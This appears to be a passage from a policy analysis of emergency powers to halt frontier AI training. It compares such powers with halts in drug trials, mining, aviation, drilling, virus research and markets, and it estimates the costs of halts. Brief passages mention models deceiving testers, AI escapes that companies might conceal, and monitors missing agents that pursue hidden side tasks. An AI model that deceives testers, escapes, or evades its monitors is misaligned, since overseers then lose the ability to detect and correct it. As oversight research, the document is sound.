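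The usual reply is that NEPA is only one law among many. The Clean Air Act cut pollution, and bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals worked well. Anyone who uses NEPA to predict how AI rules will turn out needs to explain why those rules would resemble NEPA more than these successes, not just show that regulation can go wrong.

NEPA's delays seem to come mainly from three features combined: work cannot start without approval, the duty to study has no clear limit, and many outsiders can sue. An AI licensing system would have the first feature and could easily acquire the other two. The permits in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have carried this risk, although the bill gave officials 60 days to decide. The comparison is much weaker for a halt power, because a developer can start and continue its work without asking permission.

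NEPA delays a project by default, whereas a halt begins only when officials decide to impose one, as they did with the 2010 moratorium on deep-water drilling. The table shows what happens in each case if officials do nothing.

| Situation | Result if officials do nothing |
|---|---|
| A project needs an environmental review | The project waits |
| The agency has missed its two-year deadline | The project still waits, unless the applicant gets a court to set a new date |
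| An AI developer needs a licence to start training | Training does not start |
| Officials have a halt power but have not used it | Training continues |
| A halt order is in force and has an expiry date | The halt ends on that date |
| A halt order is in force and has no expiry date | The halt continues |

An understaffed or timid agency therefore causes too much delay under NEPA, but if it had the power to halt training, it would probably use it too rarely. But once a halt order without an expiry date is in force, the developer has to wait for officials to finish examining its model, much as a railway company waits for its impact statement. Officials who fear blame for a disaster have little reason to hurry.

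## How halt powers have worked in other fields

Governments have long had powers to halt dangerous work in medicine, mining, aviation, oil drilling, virus research and finance. Officials use some of these powers every week and others only after a disaster. The table compares one halt power from each field.

| Halt | Who decides | Trigger | How often | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
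| Clinical holds on US drug trials | A division director at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Too much risk to patients, or too little information to judge it | 380 in fiscal 2022 at the FDA's drug centre alone | Median of 74 days in one set of cancer-drug holds | More than half of the new applications held in fiscal 2013 went ahead within a year |
| Withdrawal orders in US mines | A federal mine inspector | For imminent-danger orders, a danger that could kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it | No separate count; 1,777 "elevated enforcement actions" in fiscal 2025 | Until an inspector finds that the danger has gone | Effect on injuries unclear |
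| Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for US flights | Two similar crashes in five months | Once | 20 months | The aircraft returned with redesigned software |
| Deepwater drilling moratorium | The Interior Secretary | The Deepwater Horizon blowout | Once, then reissued | Six months planned; a court blocked it after 25 days | A second moratorium lasted three months |
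| Funding pause on virus research | The White House and federal funding agencies | Accidents at government laboratories | Once; a similar suspension began in 2025 | 12 months planned, 38 in practice | 10 of 21 projects got exemptions |
| China's stock-market circuit breaker | Nobody; it was automatic | A 5% or 7% move in a share index | On two of its four days | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | The regulator suspended it |

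### Clinical holds on drug trials

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an application describing the drug, the animal tests and the planned trial. The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend it. An AI halt power would likewise let training go ahead unless the government intervened.

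A hold mainly restricts giving the drug to people. According to FDA guidance, a study on hold cannot recruit new patients, and existing patients should stop taking the drug unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. The developer can still run animal tests, improve its manufacturing and analyse the data it has, which is often the work it must do to end the hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* lists typical reasons for a hold, each of which gives the developer a fairly specific problem to fix, such as a potentially harmful impurity, a drug that breaks down during the trial, or animal data that do not support the planned dose.

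Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reported 380 clinical holds at the FDA's drug centre in fiscal 2022, up from 198 in 2012. Of the 380, 121 were partial holds, which let some of the work continue. The Wall Street Journal counted 747 holds across the agency in 2022, according to an article on the blog Awesome Capital (2024). It also found that holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose by 43%. The FDA may have become stricter or received more applications with problems.

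In fiscal 2013 the drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those 125 became active within a year. Some of the others may have failed for commercial reasons rather than because of the hold.

Holds on clinical trials already under way can be more disruptive than holds on trials that have not started. Among 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, 29 concerned toxicity, and those 29 took a median of 74 days to resolve. Companies do not disclose every hold, so the disclosed ones may not be typical.

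The FDA must explain a clinical hold on a trial in writing within 30 days. Once the developer has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to lift the hold or say what is still wrong, according to archived FDA guidance. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) adds that an application may become inactive if the hold lasts more than a year. The trial cannot start until the FDA gives permission, so it stays on hold if the agency answers late. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would lapse if officials were late.

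The number of people clinical holds protect is hard to measure, because the patients never receive the drug in the form the FDA objected to. Holds also slow safety research. Developers use trials to find side effects that animal tests miss, and stopping a trial delays those findings along with any benefit to patients.

### Withdrawal orders in mines

A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must determine how far the danger extends and order the operator to remove people from that area. The U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions* exempts certain people from the order, including anyone the operator needs to eliminate the danger. The rest of the mine can keep operating. The order ends when an inspector determines that the danger no longer exists.

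The law defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before someone can correct it. This definition is much narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, under which a risk can be "imminent" even if no harm is likely soon. The exemption for repair workers would also be useful in an AI statute, since an order suspending a model's development might otherwise stop engineers from fixing it.

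Inspectors can also order people out when an operator misses the deadline for correcting a violation. If a mine has a pattern of serious violations, inspectors issue a withdrawal order for each new serious violation until the mine passes a complete inspection with none.

Regulators can underuse even a routine power. The Labor Department's inspector general concluded that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) issued too few orders when operators missed deadlines for fixing problems, according to Mondaq's *Inspector General's Findings Introduce New Pressures on MSHA Enforcement*. The article partly defends the agency, arguing that inspectors had large areas to cover and often could not return by the deadline, so operators had probably fixed many of the problems before inspectors returned.

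MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* lets readers compare enforcement with injuries over four decades. It counts "elevated enforcement actions" but does not define the term, which may cover more than withdrawal orders.

| | Elevated actions, 1984 | Elevated actions, 2025 | Injuries per 200,000 hours, 1984 | Injuries per 200,000 hours, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines | 5,281 | 426 | 6.89 | 2.73 |
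| Metal and other mines | 451 | 1,351 | 4.59 | 1.52 |

Elevated actions fell by 92% in coal mines and tripled in other mines, yet injury rates fell by 60% or more in both. These figures don't show what effect the orders had, because machinery, the number of mines and the way companies report injuries also changed. Researchers have used imminent-danger orders to study what leads to falls in mines, but measuring the orders' effect would require comparing similar mines that did and did not receive one.

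A single order can still have an obvious benefit, as when an inspector clears people from under a roof that then collapses. But the national figures cannot show how often this happens, or how many hours of work mines lose to orders when the roof would have held.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

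After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and that decision contributed to the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and Europe followed a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March 2019, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had linked the two crashes.

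The grounding stopped normal flights, but Boeing could continue the engineering work needed to make the aircraft safe, and the FAA could authorise test flights. During the review, engineers found further problems, including one in the flight computer and another in the wiring. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020 on condition that airlines installed new software, changed the wiring and retrained their pilots.

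Grounding the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly, including compensation to airlines, and the company stopped production for about four months in 2020. Nobody knows how many crashes the grounding prevented, but its safety benefit is easier to establish than that of most of the other halts because investigators had found the cause of the earlier crashes and the redesign dealt with it.

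The FAA acted faster when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day and approved an inspection procedure within three weeks. Each aircraft could return to service once it passed inspection. This halt was much shorter because the fault was visible and engineers could check for it one aircraft at a time.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling of new wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 permitted wells but exempted the relief wells that BP was drilling to stop the leak. Halting the relief wells too would have prolonged the spill.

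Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June. His ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), found that the department had not connected its evidence to such a broad order. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The department's report discussed only BP and the Deepwater Horizon and did not analyze the 33 other sites, where most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.

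The department had also changed the moratorium's scope without explaining why. Outside experts had reviewed a draft that recommended a moratorium on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, but the final order applied from 500 feet. The published summary still implied that the experts had endorsed the moratorium, and eight of them publicly objected. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General traced the misleading wording to a White House edit that put a sentence about peer review directly after the moratorium recommendation. Salazar apologised, and investigators concluded that it had been a mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading* (2010).

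Feldman may have been too quick to dismiss some evidence of a wider danger. Shear rams are blades in a blowout preventer that are supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. In one study, the rams on three of six tested rigs failed to cut the pipe at a given pressure. A larger study found failures in 7.5% of 214 samples. Feldman reasonably objected that this did not explain a limit of 500 feet. But if several rigs shared a weakness in their last safeguard, the danger was not confined to one company. The government also feared that it could not cope with a second blowout while the first was still taking up its resources, which is a reasonable argument for a short general halt and could apply to an AI emergency too.

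An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium on 8 July, because the government had not shown that irreparable harm was likely without it (ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010)). Four days later Salazar issued a new one. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks ahead of schedule, but companies still had to wait for permits, and the department did not approve another new deepwater well of the affected kind until February 2011.

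Predictions of job losses were much worse than the measured effect. Feldman cited an estimate that 150,000 jobs depended directly on offshore work, but that was the size of the industry, not a forecast of job losses. The economist Joseph Aldy later found that employment in Louisiana's most oil-dependent coastal parishes had risen after the spill. He measured the combined effect of the spill, the moratorium and the clean-up, which brought a lot of work to the region, so the moratorium alone may still have reduced employment. The moratorium gave the department time to introduce stricter rules, but its effect on the number of blowouts is unknown.

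### The pause on virus research

Virologists sometimes alter a virus to make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural changes to watch for. This is called gain-of-function research, although the term also covers a lot of harmless genetics. In 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work for about a year, after two teams made a dangerous bird flu virus transmissible between mammals.

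The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they had made officials less confident in laboratory safety in general. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced a halt to new and continuing funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

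The pause limited federal funding but did not ban the research. Agencies stopped work they paid for under contracts, but merely asked researchers with existing grants to pause (U.S. government, 2014). Privately funded laboratories could continue. The pause also did not cover computer modelling or experiments on isolated genes, because they did not produce a live virus.

The 2014 US pause on research funding soon affected useful safety work. Kanta Subbarao of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases wanted to adapt the MERS virus to infect mice, because researchers had no small animal for testing drugs and vaccines. According to KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), the pause stopped the project during an outbreak. Another scientist, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, received an order that covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation.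 Minutes from NSABB (2014), the government's advisory board on biosecurity, record that officials had not meant to include such work and sent letters to clarify this.

An agency head could exempt a project from the pause in writing if the work was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The MERS mouse projects got exemptions within about two months. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, supported letting the MERS projects resume because the changes were unlikely to make the virus more contagious in people (GBH's *NIH allows restart of MERS research that had been questioned* (2014)). By the end of the pause, officials had exempted 10 of the 21 projects covered, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. If nearly half the projects qualified as urgently necessary, the original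 order was probably too broad, although the exemptions limited the damage.

The pause was supposed to last 12 months but lasted 38. It could end only when the government adopted a new funding policy, so the remaining researchers could do nothing in their own laboratories to end it. Before adopting one, officials wanted an assessment of the risks and benefits. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu teams, predicted that putting numbers on them would be "close to impossible".

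In a draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity praised the risk assessment of this research but noted how little data existed on laboratory accidents. The assessors could estimate how much more dangerous an altered virus was than a natural one, but not how likely either was to escape, so even a fivefold increase in risk might leave the risk tiny. The working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. The government took another 19 months to lift its pause on funding for the research.

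The policy that replaced the pause required a panel of health officials to review the riskiest proposals. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), did not consider it "a particularly significant change". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had welcomed the pause, called the review a small step forward but thought it should reject such experiments. It is still unknown whether the pause made a laboratory-caused pandemic less likely. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, relaying a report in Science, described the 11 projects not exempted from the pause as probably obsolete, though Fouchier still hoped to resubmit his.

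A wider suspension began under an executive order in May 2025. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, including at least 22 related to tuberculosis. In July 2026 a new policy prohibited federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, but an NIH notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept the suspended projects on hold until agencies had written guidance and set up review bodies. As in 2014, researchers with harmless projects have to wait for officials to finish this work. The notice gives agencies 120 days to write the guidance, whereas the U.S. government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) allows 180.

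### China's circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far, to give investors time to think. China introduced one on 1 January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if the change reached 7%, the market closed for the day. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), the market closed early on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

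The second limit was too close to the first. Once prices had fallen by 5%, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, which gave them a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Researchers disagree about how much the circuit breaker contributed to the fall. Kim, Suardi and Zhao's *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, increased volatility and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what investors know. Another analysis of prices within each day found no magnet effect. The regulator's spokesman told reporters that the mechanism had done more harm than good but was not the main reason for the slump (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*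 (2016)). With only four days of evidence, it is hard to separate panic about the breaker from panic about the economy.

The trading halts interrupted the trades that would have shown investors what shares were worth. An automatic AI halt could have a similar problem if developers could predict when it would be triggered. A company that expected its model to cross a test threshold next week might rush to finish its training run first, or avoid running the test.

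### What frequent use depends on

Specialists issue clinical holds and mine withdrawal orders, which usually apply to one drug or one part of a mine and normally end when someone fixes a particular fault. Political leaders authorized the drilling moratorium and the virus pause, which applied to whole categories of work, and lifting them depended mainly on the government finishing reviews and writing new rules. The six halts therefore give some support to the idea that officials can use a halt power routinely if its scope is narrow, experts hold it and the conditions for lifting a halt are clear.

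The grounding of the 737 MAX was an exception. The FAA had plenty of expertise and its order covered only one type of aircraft, but the agency still hesitated until a second crash. An order that costs billions of dollars is hard to issue even when experts hold the power. China's stock market circuit breaker was a different kind of exception, since it failed despite having a very clear end point. Its halts ended after a set time, whether or not the panic had passed.

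How often officials use a halt power also depends on how much there is to halt. The FDA's drug centre receives well over a thousand new applications a year, while only a few companies build frontier models. If those companies produced 40 new models a year and officials halted the same share as the FDA did in 2013, there would be three or four halts a year, which might be too few for officials to become good at using the power. They could gain more practice if the law also let them stop a single experiment or one risky use of a model.

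The comparison cannot show that narrow scope causes frequent use. Regulators may use a power often because the dangers are common, and then develop clear rules through practice. The comparison also covers only six cases, five of them American, and they were not chosen at random. The rarely used powers are well known because they followed disasters or went badly, and cases in which officials considered a halt and decided against it are missing.

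The dangers in most of these fields were also better understood than those of AI. An inspector can measure the methane in a mine, and a toxicologist can look for signs of liver damage in a blood test. An AI developer can often find and close an unwanted route to the internet, so an order to close it could have an equally clear condition for being lifted. But if a model deceives its testers, it may be that nobody knows what caused the deception or how to prove that it has stopped.

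## What repeated halts would cost training and safety research

Companies that train large models already stop and restart their runs many times, usually because hardware has failed. An hour-long halt would cost a developer little more than one of these failures. A halt of several weeks would be expensive mainly because chips would sit idle and schedules would slip.

### Restarting a training run

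Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained on about 16,000 chips, and the run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Staff had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Automatic systems handled almost all the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

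Engineers also stop and restart runs to change the code or data. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted 9,582 such restarts in three months across the Chinese company's language-model training jobs, 17% of all recorded incidents. Restarts split one job on 1,000 chips into 28 runs in ten days.

To restart a run, the training system finds enough working chips, rebuilds the network connections between them, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since it was saved. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that each process can load its part of the checkpoint only after the connections are back, so the two steps cannot overlap. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for these steps at Meta. Finding replacement chips could take up to five minutes, unless the company kept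 spares ready. Rebuilding the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

Larger runs fail more often and take longer to recover. Meta's engineers expected a run on 100,000 chips to fail every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to recover, which would leave eight minutes in every 18 for training. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also warns that restarts can take up most of the training time at this scale. Meta's solution was to divide the chips into groups and let the healthy groups continue while one restarted.

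| Training job | Chips | Time spent on useful training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 54 days | 16,000 | More than 90% | Measured |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Measured |
| Recent Meta job | 32,000 | 95–97% | Measured |
| Meta, usual restart method | 100,000 | 44% | Calculated from failure rate and recovery time |
| Meta, restarting one group at a time | 98,000 | 80% | Calculated from a measured recovery time of three minutes |

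Meta's new method would not help with a halt order, because the order would stop every group at once. But even a full restart is cheap. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that is no longer the newest, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a ten-minute restart of 100,000 chips costs about $46,000. Losing half an hour of work since the last checkpoint would cost another $137,000. A developer with a few minutes' warning could save a checkpoint first and avoid most of the second cost.

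Another reason for an order to allow time for an orderly shutdown is that a data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts almost instantly when a whole training job starts or stops. Meta's engineers found that these swings were already straining the grid in 2024.

All of these figures come from runs that engineers were trying to restart as soon as possible. After a halt of several weeks, the developer may have given the chips to another team and updated the software on them. Wan and colleagues found that when a run restarts with new code and then fails, engineers struggle to tell whether the code or the hardware caused the failure. At Meta, tracing the source of corrupted calculations took from several hours to several days. Tracing would take longer if the people who knew the run had moved to other projects. Two days is a plausible guess for restarting after a long halt, but a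 scattered team might need much longer.

### Lost time and idle chips

If a developer receives *n* halt orders in a year, each lasting *D* days, and needs *r* days to restart after each one, it loses this share of the year:

*n*(*D* + *r*) / 365

The formula assumes that the orders do not overlap and that each one stops all of the developer's work. The table applies it to a developer with 100,000 chips, at two days per restart and $2.74 per chip-hour.

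| Orders in a year | Length of each | Days lost | Share of the year | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 days | 20 | 5.5% | $132 million |
| 4 | 18 days | 80 | 22% | $526 million |
| 1 | 30 days | 32 | 9% | $210 million |
| 10 | 3 days | 50 | 14% | $329 million |
| 1 | 135 days | 137 | 37.5% | $901 million |

The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the FRONTIER Act would allow a halt of up to about 135 days without a renewal. A single 18-day order would cost $118 million, excluding the two restart days.

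Ten three-day orders set a developer back more than one 30-day order, although they halt work for the same number of days, because the developer has to restart ten times. Short orders are still a good way to limit the damage from a false alarm. But if officials keep issuing them over the same problem, the developer may be better off with one longer order and a clear list of repairs. Four orders a year against one company would be a lot, since a rate like the FDA's would produce about four a year across the whole industry.

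The dollar figures are rough. The median advertised price for an H100 in October was $3.53 an hour, which would raise the cost of 18 idle days to $152 million. Newer chips usually cost more to rent, but rental prices include the owner's profit and electricity that an idle chip mostly does not use. A company that owns its chips has already paid for them, so its loss is whatever they could have produced or earned.

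The cost of idle chips could also weaken the incentive to obey a halt. At $2.74 an hour each, 100,000 idle chips cost $6.6 million a day, while the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty is at most $10 million a day for each violation. A company with more than about 150,000 idle chips would lose more by obeying than by paying the maximum fine for a single violation. The threat of prison for wilful violations would then matter more than the fine.

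The cost of a missed schedule is harder to calculate because it depends on when the halt occurs. Developers plan to use their clusters almost continuously because, as *TrainMover* (2024) explains, they have to recover the large cost of building them. Suppose a developer has rented a cluster until the end of March and expects to finish its run in mid-March. A 20-day loss would leave the run unfinished when the lease ended, and the developer might have to wait months for another cluster of the same size. The same loss early in the year, with no deadline soon after, might delay the release by only 20 days.

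### When the chips can do other work

An order to halt training of one model costs less if the developer can use the chips for something else. OpenAI, for example, continued smaller training runs during its August pause in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer uses 60,000 chips to train one model, 30,000 to train its successor and 10,000 to serve customers. Officials halt the first model, and the developer moves 50,000 of those chips to other work, mostly on the successor. The remaining 10,000 sit idle for 18 days, which costs about $12 million. Now suppose the order also covers the successor, because the developer trained it on the first model's answers. This stops 90,000 chips. If customers and other research can use only 20,000 of them, leaving the other 70,000 idle for the same period costs about $83 million.

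The true loss is somewhat larger in both cases, because the reassigned chips are used for work the developer considered less valuable. A company unsure which derived models the FRONTIER Act covers might also stop work on some that officials did not intend to halt, adding to the loss. Officials could prevent much of this waste by listing in the order which of the company's other models it covers.

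### A month's halt when research is speeding up

A month's halt sets a developer back further when its research is moving faster. The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

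Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index, the main measure, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), an earlier estimate, made before Anthropic's latest internal models were included, was about 1.7.

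At 1.9 times the old pace, a company that stops for a month loses progress that would once have taken 1.9 months. Across METR's range of analyses, the loss would be between 1.1 and 2.9 months. Four 18-day orders, with restarts, would take up 80 calendar days, or about 150 days of progress at the old pace. A rival that kept working would still gain only 80 days, but it would make more progress in each of them than it would have at the old pace.

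The loss could also grow after the halt ends. Suppose a company's pace depends only on how good its models are, because the models do much of the research. A month's halt then delays everything that follows by a month. If the pace later reaches four times the old one, the company will be behind by as much research as it used to do in four months. In practice it would probably catch up a little, because new chips would keep arriving and outsiders would keep publishing ideas during the halt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

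METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

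The disagreement affects which kind of halt would slow a company most. Tadepalli uses a model, developed by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that Anthropic's models may now make its researchers about ten times as productive, though she calls this figure very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times.

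If Cotra is right, an order against all internal use of AI would cut research labour to a tenth and progress to 28% of its earlier rate, even if every chip stayed available for experiments. An order against only the newest model would slow progress much less. If the previous model made researchers five times as productive (an invented figure), progress would continue at 68% of its earlier rate. An order that stopped experiments would bring progress close to zero, because researchers could not find out which ideas worked. Under Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share, which is lower than METR's 80%, limits on experiments look more effective and limits on internal use less effective.

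### Safety research on a halted model

Some safety research is impossible without the halted model, and some could continue as if nothing had happened.

| Work | Runs the halted model | Changes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing its abilities and behaviour | Yes | Usually not |
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside the model) | Yes | Usually not |
| Testing whether a monitor catches its bad behaviour | Yes | No |
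| Training the model to remove a fault | Yes | Yes |
| Reading records of a past incident | No | No |
| Securing the computers it runs on | No | No |
| Developing methods on other models | No | No |

Researchers could often use a weaker model instead, but the results might not apply to the halted one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored an AI agent for signs that it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. A monitor that catches a weaker agent may therefore miss a stronger one, and the developer would have to test it on the stronger agent to find out.

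Outside testers need access too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. An order against all internal use could have prevented such a test, or limited it to reading code and old records. METR also relies on developers for access to models and computing for its evaluations.

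A halt would also slow safety researchers who used the halted model to write code or run experiments, even if they were not studying it. The loss might be smaller than Greenblatt's formula implies for progress in general. METR measured improvement on tasks with clear answers. Much safety research has no clear answers, so AI may speed it up less. An order could reduce the harm by leaving the company's previous model in use, if that model did not have the same fault.

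Nobody outside the companies can say how much safety research a halt would interrupt. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. If safety work uses a small share of the chips, officials could exempt it at little risk. In that case, interrupted safety work would also be a small part of what the developer lost, so the developer should not make it the main argument against an order.

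### An exemption for safety research

The simplest exemption would let developers run the saved model on isolated machines without training it further. This would allow most testing, interpretability and monitoring work, but many repairs would still be prohibited, because a fault in what a model has learned usually has to be trained out. A developer who can't make those repairs might be unable to meet the conditions for ending the halt.

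A halt order could block even a repair that doesn't change the model. If a developer trained a new safety classifier mainly on the halted model's answers, the classifier might count as a derived model under the FRONTIER Act. The order would then forbid the repair meant to get it lifted, unless the Secretary had granted an exemption.

A better exemption could allow training as well, under conditions that an inspector can check:

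- the developer names the fault and the planned repair in advance;
- the work stays on isolated machines, within a fixed limit on computing;
- the developer keeps complete logs and gives the government the results, including failures;
- nobody uses the repaired model, or its answers, for any other purpose until the order ends.

The computing limit could be fairly high. If 2,000 H100 chips each performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would complete about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in 18 days, roughly 1% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. That is enough for many tests and small training experiments but far too little to repeat a frontier model's main training run.

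The limit would not prevent all abuse, because a modest amount of reinforcement learning can sometimes improve a finished model a lot. Safety work and ordinary development also overlap. Testers measuring how well a model can hack have to get its best performance out of it, and some of their methods would also help someone make it better at hacking. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably might fix a dangerous fault, but it would also make the model more useful to customers. A company could call either kind of work safety research with some justification.

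Officials should therefore look at what the developer does with the results as well as why it is doing the work. Under the ban on other uses, the developer would gain little from a better model, because it could not use or copy it. It would still learn methods it could apply elsewhere. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for letting it find the fault, particularly if the government learns the same methods from the logs.

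Work that meets the conditions should be exempt automatically. In the 2014 pause on virus research, some useful projects waited about two months for individual exemptions, longer than a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last. An automatic exemption would be easier to abuse in the first few days, so an order could begin with a complete stop of perhaps 48 hours while inspectors secured the weights and logs.

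### Indirect costs

Estimates of the remaining costs are mostly informed guesswork, because there has been only one real order and it did not stop training. Lawyers would need engineers to explain the evidence, often the same engineers who were trying to repair the model. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a developer that received four orders in a year might have to prepare for four hearings, each on different facts. A large company could afford the legal fees but might not have enough people who understood the fault.

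Officials can also delay a release without issuing an order. In the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), the AI executive Aaron Poynton argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would leave a meaningful competitive gap. He predicted that lawyers would soon ask whether skipping the review created a risk, and that investors would ask whether taking part showed responsibility. Poynton offered no data and had an interest in lighter regulation. But at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 90 days would bring nearly as much progress as six months did at the old rate. His prediction about lawyers also seems plausible for halts. After several orders, a company might ask officials for approval before every large training run, and the emergency power would then work like an informal licence.

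Repeated halts could also drive staff away. Researchers who want to work on the newest models might move to a rival not under a halt order, and the company might lose people it needed to fix the problem that led to the halt. Such people would have other offers. One member of METR's team, for example, received one from Anthropic and declined it. Short halts probably carry little risk of this, since staff already put up with failed runs and cancelled projects.

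Repeated halts may do the most indirect harm by making companies reluctant to report incidents, because officials depend on those reports to know when a halt is needed. Suppose each report carries a 5% chance of an 18-day order that would cost the company $118 million in idle chips. Reporting then has an expected cost of about $6 million. If officials would discover only one in five concealed incidents, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed about $30 million for reporting to cost less. These probabilities are invented, and many companies would report anyway because the law required it or because they wanted the problem solved. But companies have more reason to stay silent when they expect longer and broader orders.

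Large penalties for concealment and protection for employees who report incidents themselves would help. Officials could also issue narrower orders to companies that report promptly, as long as the danger allowed it. If a company reported an escape within hours, it might have to stop only the activity involved, but if it hid the escape, officials would have good reason to halt everything until they knew what else it had left out.

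## When a halt makes AI safer: models and arguments

A halt is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm. Suppose the halt costs *C*, the feared harm would cost *L*, and the halt would prevent a share *r* of that harm. Halting pays when the probability of the harm is greater than

*C* / (*rL*)

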